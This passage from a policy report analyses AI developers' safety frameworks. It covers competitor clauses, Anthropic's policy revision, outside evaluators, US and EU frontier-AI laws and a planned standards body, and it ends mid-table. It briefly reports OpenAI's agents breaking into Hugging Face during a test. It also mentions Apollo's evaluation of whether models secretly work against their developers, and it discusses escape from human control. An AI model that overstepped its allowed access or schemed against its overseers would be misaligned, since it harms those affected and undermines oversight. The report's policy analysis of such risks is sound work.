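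Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A rival's release could therefore mean that the safeguards are never required, and the company would have no exception to announce. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has used these provisions. Amazon, however, may have meant only a comparison with internet search. Google DeepMind removed its broadest sentence in September 2025, but its framework still allowed weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable.

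Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. Anthropic argued that it would add little to a danger another developer had already created. OpenAI argued that its safeguards would achieve less if a rival's model were unprotected. OpenAI's argument has some force, because an attacker who can use an unprotected model gains little from getting past the filters on another. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about losing business to less careful rivals, although that reason appears in none of the frameworks.

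### Can a company tell what its rivals are doing?

To use such a clause properly, a company would have to know that a rival's model is as dangerous as it seems and that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can often establish either. Anthropic could not be sure whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, even with full access to the model. It would know far less about a competitor's model and would have to rely partly on system cards and press releases that use different tests or exaggerate performance.

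Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret so that attackers cannot study them, and testing a chatbot does not show how well its developer protects the model weights. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. A company under commercial pressure also has a strong incentive to conclude that its rival is careless.

Even an accurate comparison would not guarantee that the total risk stays the same. An attacker might not know about the less protected model, or might find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths could also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts more people at risk. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human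 control, adding a second model with the same, independent chance raises the risk of at least one escape to almost 2%.

Companies may have a legal reason to be cautious about using these clauses. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

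### How standards could fall in three steps

Suppose four developers each have filters that stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon.

1. One developer releases a new model with filters that stop only 80.
2. The other three invoke their competitor clauses. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each must stay more protective than the rival, so each lowers its filters to stop 81.
3. A year later, one of the four plans a model with filters that stop 75. That would have looked reckless beside 95, but it is only slightly worse than 81. The company goes ahead, and the others can drop to 76.

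OpenAI's condition requires a company to keep stronger safeguards than its least careful rival, but still lets it weaken them as that rival does. The decline could even begin by mistake. If one of the three had wrongly estimated that the first company's filters stopped only 70 attempts, it could have weakened its own to stop 71 and become the least protective of the four while believing it was keeping its promise.

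Williams and colleagues call this kind of sudden fall a "race to the bottom". They also describe a slower version, in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody tracks the total. The clause is also a poor deterrent in the two-firm game because a rival's safeguards are hard to check. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that has invoked its clause, so the decline remains a prediction.

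### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Version 3.1, which Anthropic published in April with mostly minor changes, sets those plans and recommendations side by side.

| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
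|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those it has now | Make a strong case that misuse or theft will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Withstand well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could resist theft by states |
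| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log all critical development work, test models for dangerous tendencies and pursue ambitious security research | Withstand top-tier states and malicious insiders, including the company's own chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but in the other two it recommends more than it is willing to promise to do alone. GovAI explains that under the old policy, the company started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and will go further only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards.

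If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will still delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that case and it cannot yet match them. Both promises depend on strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Rivals' safeguards are hard to verify, which made it risky to lower standards in response and also makes it harder to trigger a promise to raise them.

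Anthropic has promised to try to match a rival's better safeguards at similar cost. The promise also covers less advanced models, though the company will not necessarily delay a model to match those safeguards. GovAI welcomed this as support for a race to the top and encouraged other companies to make the same promise.

Anthropic also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant further risks. Each report must assess the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. In the Roadmap, Anthropic will publicly list safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It does not treat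 the goals as binding, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it has failed to meet them.

### Honest revision or broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy had given Anthropic the wrong incentives. If staff found that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would have had to introduce extremely expensive protections or stop work, so they had a reason to find that it had not. He thought Anthropic could not achieve security against the best-resourced states in the time available without something close to a years-long pause. Some rivals would have used such a pause to try to get ahead. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, such as the filters against biological misuse, which he believed Anthropic would have made less robust without its policy.

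GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it formally and then invoke the competitor clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that it was better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later, but still held Anthropic responsible for having made it. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who had heard from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking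 its word.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that the old competitor clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had reached a dangerous threshold or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic could be the first to reach such a threshold without the protections it recommends to everyone else. He expected this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

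Karnofsky makes a good case that Anthropic's old promise was a poor guide to what it would do. That also means the companies that copied the promise were copying something Anthropic later judged unworkable. For example, when METR last compared the frameworks, in December 2025, G42 still said that it must pause development if it could not secure a model. G42's written promise on this point may now be stronger than that of Anthropic, which it resembled.

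### Did rivals follow Anthropic's retreat?

GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. By July 2026 there was some evidence of this. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The published texts still support the reviewers' conclusion about Anthropic and OpenAI.

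The dates offer only limited support for the idea that the others were copying version 3.0.

| Company | Framework in force in June 2026 | Timing relative to version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Ten months before |
| xAI | August 2025 | Six months before |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | Six weeks after |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | Seven weeks after |

OpenAI's competitor clause cannot have been a reaction to version 3.0, because OpenAI had introduced it the year before. xAI had not revised its framework. Only Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions soon enough afterwards to raise the suspicion of copying. The reviewers said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions and that Meta had also weakened its commitments, but they did not say which revisions made these changes. Both companies had already made some commitments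 depend on other developers' models in February 2025.

Six or seven weeks is also a short time to rewrite a framework. Karnofsky had begun pressing for Anthropic's rewrite a year before it appeared. Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe gave every large developer a reason to update its documents that spring. Meta or Google DeepMind could still have softened a sentence at the last moment after seeing Anthropic's changes, but their new versions also added protections. Google DeepMind expanded its coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta added coverage of loss of control.

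The case for imitation is stronger for the earlier competitor clauses. OpenAI introduced its clause six months after Anthropic had broadened its own. Both clauses cover a rival that reaches a dangerous level without similar safeguards, and both require the company to be open about the risk. But METR had suggested a similar exception in 2023, so OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR. The Paris summit's deadline could also explain the timing of the February 2025 provisions, since companies were publishing frameworks to meet it. All these developers also faced the same risk of losing customers if they kept a strict promise and nobody else did.

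Not every follower copied Anthropic when it relaxed a rule. Anthropic's original policy required full testing at least every three months, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests. Naver's framework also had a three-month interval, and METR still recorded it more than a year after Anthropic's change. Naver has weaker models and may find the tests easier to run, but it evidently did not see Anthropic's change as a reason to extend its own interval.

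Rivals have been slower to adopt what Anthropic offered in place of its pause commitment. GovAI found in March 2026 that no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. When the Index's reviewers described the safety frameworks that July, they credited only Anthropic with outside reviews of risk reports. California and the EU require companies to give authorities some similar information, but the public may not see it.

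The rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Axios reported in August will be a clearer test. If OpenAI replaces its rule on halting development at the "Critical" level with recommendations and non-binding goals, that would be much stronger evidence of copying than anything the other companies have done so far.

### Who else restricted powerful hacking models?

Companies were also becoming more cautious in some respects in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. OpenAI did not do the same with its own most capable model, Astra. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). He wanted Astra to be generally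 available, but accepted that making it safe would take a little longer.

OpenAI did restrict some hacking abilities to people it trusted. By August it had loosened the limits on its GPT-5.6-Cyber model for trusted cybersecurity researchers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test Astra before its release. Mistral tested Large 4 with vetted partners in October, six months after Anthropic's restriction, but openly released the weights soon afterwards.

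Some form of trusted access has therefore spread, but it is not clear that other companies have copied Anthropic's decision to withhold a whole model from the public. Governments also influenced access. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. A developer that limited access after that may have been responding to the US government as much as to Anthropic's example.

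### Outside evaluators

The best-documented case of one company following another concerns outside evaluators. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman responded on 12 September 2026 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same.

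OpenAI acted on the pledge about two months later, on 16 November, by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

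The assessors have real access, but less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

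Anthropic promised broader access than OpenAI but made a more questionable choice of evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's first evaluator would be the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that anyone doing this job should have no other significant business with the company being evaluated. OpenAI, which followed Anthropic, chose specialists in AI safety and research, so it may have improved on Anthropic's choice of evaluator even though it promised less access.

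### The Joint Commitment

Between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's agreements, outside scrutiny also became part of a wider promise. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, together with OpenAI's president, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

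- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems

These promises would require changes at several of the signatories. Only months earlier, the Index's reviewers had found no audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework, no board power over deployment in Meta's, and no audit or oversight body in xAI's. But the document creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

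All six companies signed on the same day, so the signatures alone are not evidence of who influenced whom. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators, which suggests the accord extended an existing idea to four more companies. Seven weeks after signing, OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of honouring the accord. It did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz worried that the company was quietly replacing that pledge with the accord. If he is right, the weaker shared promise gave OpenAI a way to retreat from a pledge it had made to match a rival.

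### Promises to slow down, and actual delays

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observed that all these statements depended on several well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause, so their similar statements did not commit any of them to act until the others made the same commitment.

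OpenAI then slowed some of its work without waiting for anyone. Besides putting the Astra work and its largest planned training run on hold in August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff had to pause suspicious activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

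These details come from OpenAI, but they describe a costly change in conduct, and the company did not use its competitor clause to avoid it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's own test results explain the pause better than imitation does, since Anthropic had just said its models did not require one.

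Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, more than three months after OpenAI's pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and nothing in Anthropic's current policy clearly required it.

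Anthropic may have felt pressure to match OpenAI, or both companies may have reached the same view of what their models could do. Either way, Anthropic slowed down nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause did the company real harm. Six weeks may be too short to meet that test, and it is too soon after the announcement to know whether any rival will follow.

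## How do laws and standards extend the leaders' commitments to others?

Legal duties are harder to escape than voluntary promises, which a company can withdraw at any time, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's rules for powerful models include much of the same content. These laws apply even to companies that did not intend to copy anyone, but their thresholds exclude most organisations that build on or use AI.

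### From company policy to legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, and most of them match elements METR had already found in the companies' own policies.

The EU reached a similar result with a law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show the regulator that it complies with the Act in some other way.

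| Element of company frameworks | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, possibly in several tiers | Define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached |
| Protection of model weights | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights | State which attackers the security must withstand, and meet that goal |
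| Conditions for halting | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Continue development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable |

California's SB 53 most closely resembles the leaders' commitments on thresholds. Its reference to several tiers fits both Anthropic's numbered safety levels and OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. But the law mostly requires a developer to explain its approach, and a weak approach can satisfy it. For example, xAI wrote that it "may utilize" certain thresholds, which is a very easy commitment to meet.

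The duty to comply could encourage developers to make vaguer promises. A developer that promises to pause risks a penalty if it doesn't, and it could avoid that risk by promising only to consider pausing. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a retreat like Anthropic's would be lawful. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce a bolder promise in their voluntary ones.

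The Code goes further by making the decision to proceed depend on the level of risk, although each signatory largely decides for itself what level is acceptable. Each signatory must send its full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that California's SB 53 deliberately lets companies design and disclose their own practices while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for better laws later. The report adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

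New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought the text close to California's. The amendments mainly replaced the ban with a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, a practice that the companies had started themselves. New York kept some stricter details, such as requiring developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

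### Which companies must comply?

All three sets of rules use the number of operations (single calculations) it takes to train a model as a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be.

| | Computing threshold | Revenue test for the framework duty | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
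| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.01% of a year's sales, while the EU could fine it $300 million. In the two-firm game, a fine makes strict safeguards the better choice only if it exceeds what a firm gains from lax ones. A $1 million fine is unlikely to exceed that gain for a major model, although a lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity.

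Under California's revenue test, a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a model above the threshold without having to publish a framework. It would only have to release basic information about the model and report serious incidents. The EU would treat the same laboratory like any other developer.

The EU's computing threshold is also less rigid. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

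The EU's list of signatories can make safety frameworks seem more widespread than they are. It includes the large American developers, but also Cohere, the German company Aleph Alpha and many much smaller firms. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most small signatories take on just the chapters on transparency and copyright. They would be bound by commitments resembling Anthropic's policy only if they trained or heavily modified a very large model. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

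Companies that modify someone else's model rarely fall under these rules, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as providers of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

- A frontier developer has $8 billion in revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A startup has $20 million in revenue. It fine-tunes an open-weight model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, using another 10²³.
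- A bank has $30 billion in revenue and runs a supplier's model, unmodified, as a chatbot for its customers.

| | Frontier developer | Startup | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used more than 10²⁶ operations? | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue above $500 million? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Framework required by SB 53? | Yes | No | No |
| Systemic-risk duties in the EU? | Yes, at 30 times the threshold | No, since it added 1/600 of the original computing | No, since it has no model of its own |

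The startup would have to use 200 times as much computing before the EU treated it as the provider of a new model. Removing an open model's safeguards takes far less computing than the one-third threshold, so the rule is a poor test of whether a modification is dangerous. The original developer would still have systemic-risk duties, but it cannot control every copy.

The bank's size makes no difference, because it doesn't train AI models. If it used AI to decide who gets a loan, the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses would apply, but those cover things like data quality and human oversight, not weapons or loss of control.

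The framework laws apply to the leaders' rivals far more than to their customers. In the United States, nine developers had published frameworks before SB 53 passed, so the law's main effect on the developers it covers may be to stop them from withdrawing their frameworks.

### Capable models below the threshold

California's threshold also misses many leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

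Under SB 53, a company's framework has to cover only its "frontier models", meaning those above the law's compute threshold. A single very large model could make Anthropic a large frontier developer, yet the framework would not have to cover most of its products. Anthropic can still voluntarily apply its own policy to them, as it did with Opus 4. A rival that trained all its models efficiently enough to stay below the threshold might compete with the leaders without having to publish a framework.

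Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that the threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation, according to ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic had supported SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check whether it does while other developers keep their figures secret.

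David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objects that the lower threshold would cover the wrong companies. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and warned of extra costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, because most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

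Sacks has a better argument about the future. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and many more companies could afford it. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would then cover some startups, but their models might be as dangerous as today's best. The law should cover those startups if it is meant to control dangerous models, but not if it is meant to restrain powerful companies.

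One alternative is to measure the model instead of the computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular skills. Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. ITHome's *Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's "AI Speed Limit" Proposal* (2026) includes his comparison of OpenAI's models with a capability index based on many tests.

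| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete and auditors working inside the companies.

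Capability tests also have problems. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Computing is easier to use in one respect, because a company can estimate it before training begins. A sensible law could use a low computing threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which must secure them. Small developers would then pay for testing but not for expensive security they didn't need. California could reconsider its definitions, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to them by January 2027 and every year after that.

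### A framework ready to fill in

A company that does cross a threshold doesn't have to write its framework from scratch. METR's example framework for the EU Code, from August 2025, is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, with blanks for a real one to fill in. It always covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer sets tiers, lists the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

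Some tiers have numerical thresholds. A model reaches the cyber tier, for example, if it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, succeeding half the time and costing no more than hiring people. Before building such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most thieves from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities and watch for criminal use.

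In the biological tier, a follower can adopt a leader's judgement as well as its wording. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have reached an equivalent level. Under the template, any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks counts as having reached it too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. A smaller company could therefore rely on Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 without paying for its own trial. This approach errs on the side of caution, so it might lead to needless precautions if the benchmarks overstate the danger.

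Some of the template's provisions go further than the commitments in most published frameworks. For example, before a developer uses a model that can automate substantial AI research, a governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the argument that doing so is safe.

METR warns that the suggested safeguards may not be enough for their tiers and that the draft may not fully satisfy the Code. The draft also leaves the threshold for manipulation blank. Today's leading models would very likely exceed the eight-hour threshold for hacking. A developer close behind them would need to add a higher tier, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's separate template for smaller developers starts with cheaper tests.

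### The planned standards body

Templates and laws leave many details to each company. Formal standards could make those details more uniform. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international standards for managing risk. It describes such standards as documents that recognised bodies approve by consensus and review every few years. Each company writes its own safety framework and can change it at any time.

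Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set common rules for frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether SAFA already exists, but the more detailed ones describe it as still planned. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Li's Chinese summary of that reporting, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (2026), added that the working group was still discussing who should lead SAFA and had not approached some of the candidates. Membership rules were also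 undecided. SAFA does not yet have any standards for other companies to adopt.

Li reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. That last task could matter a great deal for copying, since so many existing promises are too vague to check. Two possible scientific advisers, Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, have been involved with safety frameworks from the start. METR credits Christiano with much of the original idea.

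Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have preferred to involve the government. According to Li, the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator but stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang opposed new rules. It then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

This leaves SAFA weaker than FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. SAFA is modeled on FINRA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Most brokers who deal with the public must by law join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, whereas a developer could decline to join SAFA. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety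 Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Timing is another difficulty. The six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies may well have to choose auditors before SAFA can accredit any.

### Would the leaders set the rules for everyone else?

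Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, argues that calls for stricter safety could help the top laboratories keep their lead by letting them define the rules and standards for the rest of the market, according to the Greek technology publication Infocom. Li found similar fears about SAFA within the industry, especially that developers of open models would have little part in writing its standards.

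People often reply that the rules would not apply to most companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals from three AI leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and found that all of them aimed at the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. SAFA would probably leave Meta and many developers of open models out of its first assessments, but it could include them later if their models became capable enough.

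Exemptions in existing law address much of the complaint about cost, since SB 53 doesn't require a framework from small startups. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on a $10 million testing programme. That is 20 times the share a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend, so the leaders keep an advantage, but the cost is unlikely to drive a serious competitor out of business.

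It is less certain how long those exemptions will last. Sacks warned in October that a federal bill he said Anthropic had written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. McCandlish described Anthropic's lower threshold as one for large developers, so a firm revenue test could address much of Sacks's objection.

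Exemptions do less to answer Gomez, because his complaint is also about who writes the rules. A small developer outside SAFA would be free of SAFA's duties but have no say in its standards. If the developer later grew past the threshold, it would have to follow tests and audit rules that its largest competitors had designed around their own products. Customers might also ask for SAFA's approval long before any law required it. An exemption could make the problem worse if the founders used it as an excuse not to consult smaller developers.

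Some facts count against a purely selfish motive. Anthropic expects its lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of its rivals' models. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. A company that wanted one comfortable national standard would have good reason to support such a law. Gomez does not oppose common standards in principle, either. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Cohere among ten AI companies that signed the "Paris call", which commits them to develop and follow common technical standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

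Competition law may offer smaller companies some protection. According to Infocom, lawyers have warned the leading laboratories that coordinating could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks none is necessary. If the government grants an exemption, it could require in return that smaller developers get seats and votes on any body that sets the standards.

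Governments could solve the problem more directly by writing the standards themselves. Proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would have California set baseline rules and require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom had recently signed bills to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors, which would overlap with SAFA's plans.

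If the proposals become law, the leaders will no longer be able to set their own minimum standards. They will probably keep considerable influence, though, because few organisations outside the largest developers have run these tests on frontier models.

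## Do startups and smaller model developers adopt these norms?

Most startups are too small for the framework laws to cover, so any that adopt safety norms must do so for other reasons, such as pressure from a large partner or investor, or the founders' own convictions. The most detailed evidence on this concerns the ethics principles that many companies published before anyone wrote a safety framework.

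### Principles and large partners

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021. Of the 3,790 companies contacted, 225 (6%) replied. Of the 160 startups with full data, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. Such principles typically deal with biased data and unfair results. The survey took place more than two years before Anthropic's first safety framework, so it can suggest whether startups follow large companies' norms in general, but not whether they follow these safety commitments.

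Nearly half of the startups had an arrangement to get data from a large technology firm. After adjusting for size, age and location, Bessen and colleagues found that these startups were 23 percentage points more likely than the others to have principles. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 7 to 39 points.

They also asked whether the principles had ever cost the company anything.

| What the startup did because of its principles | Startups, out of 160 | How much likelier among those sharing data with a large technology firm |
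|---|---|---|
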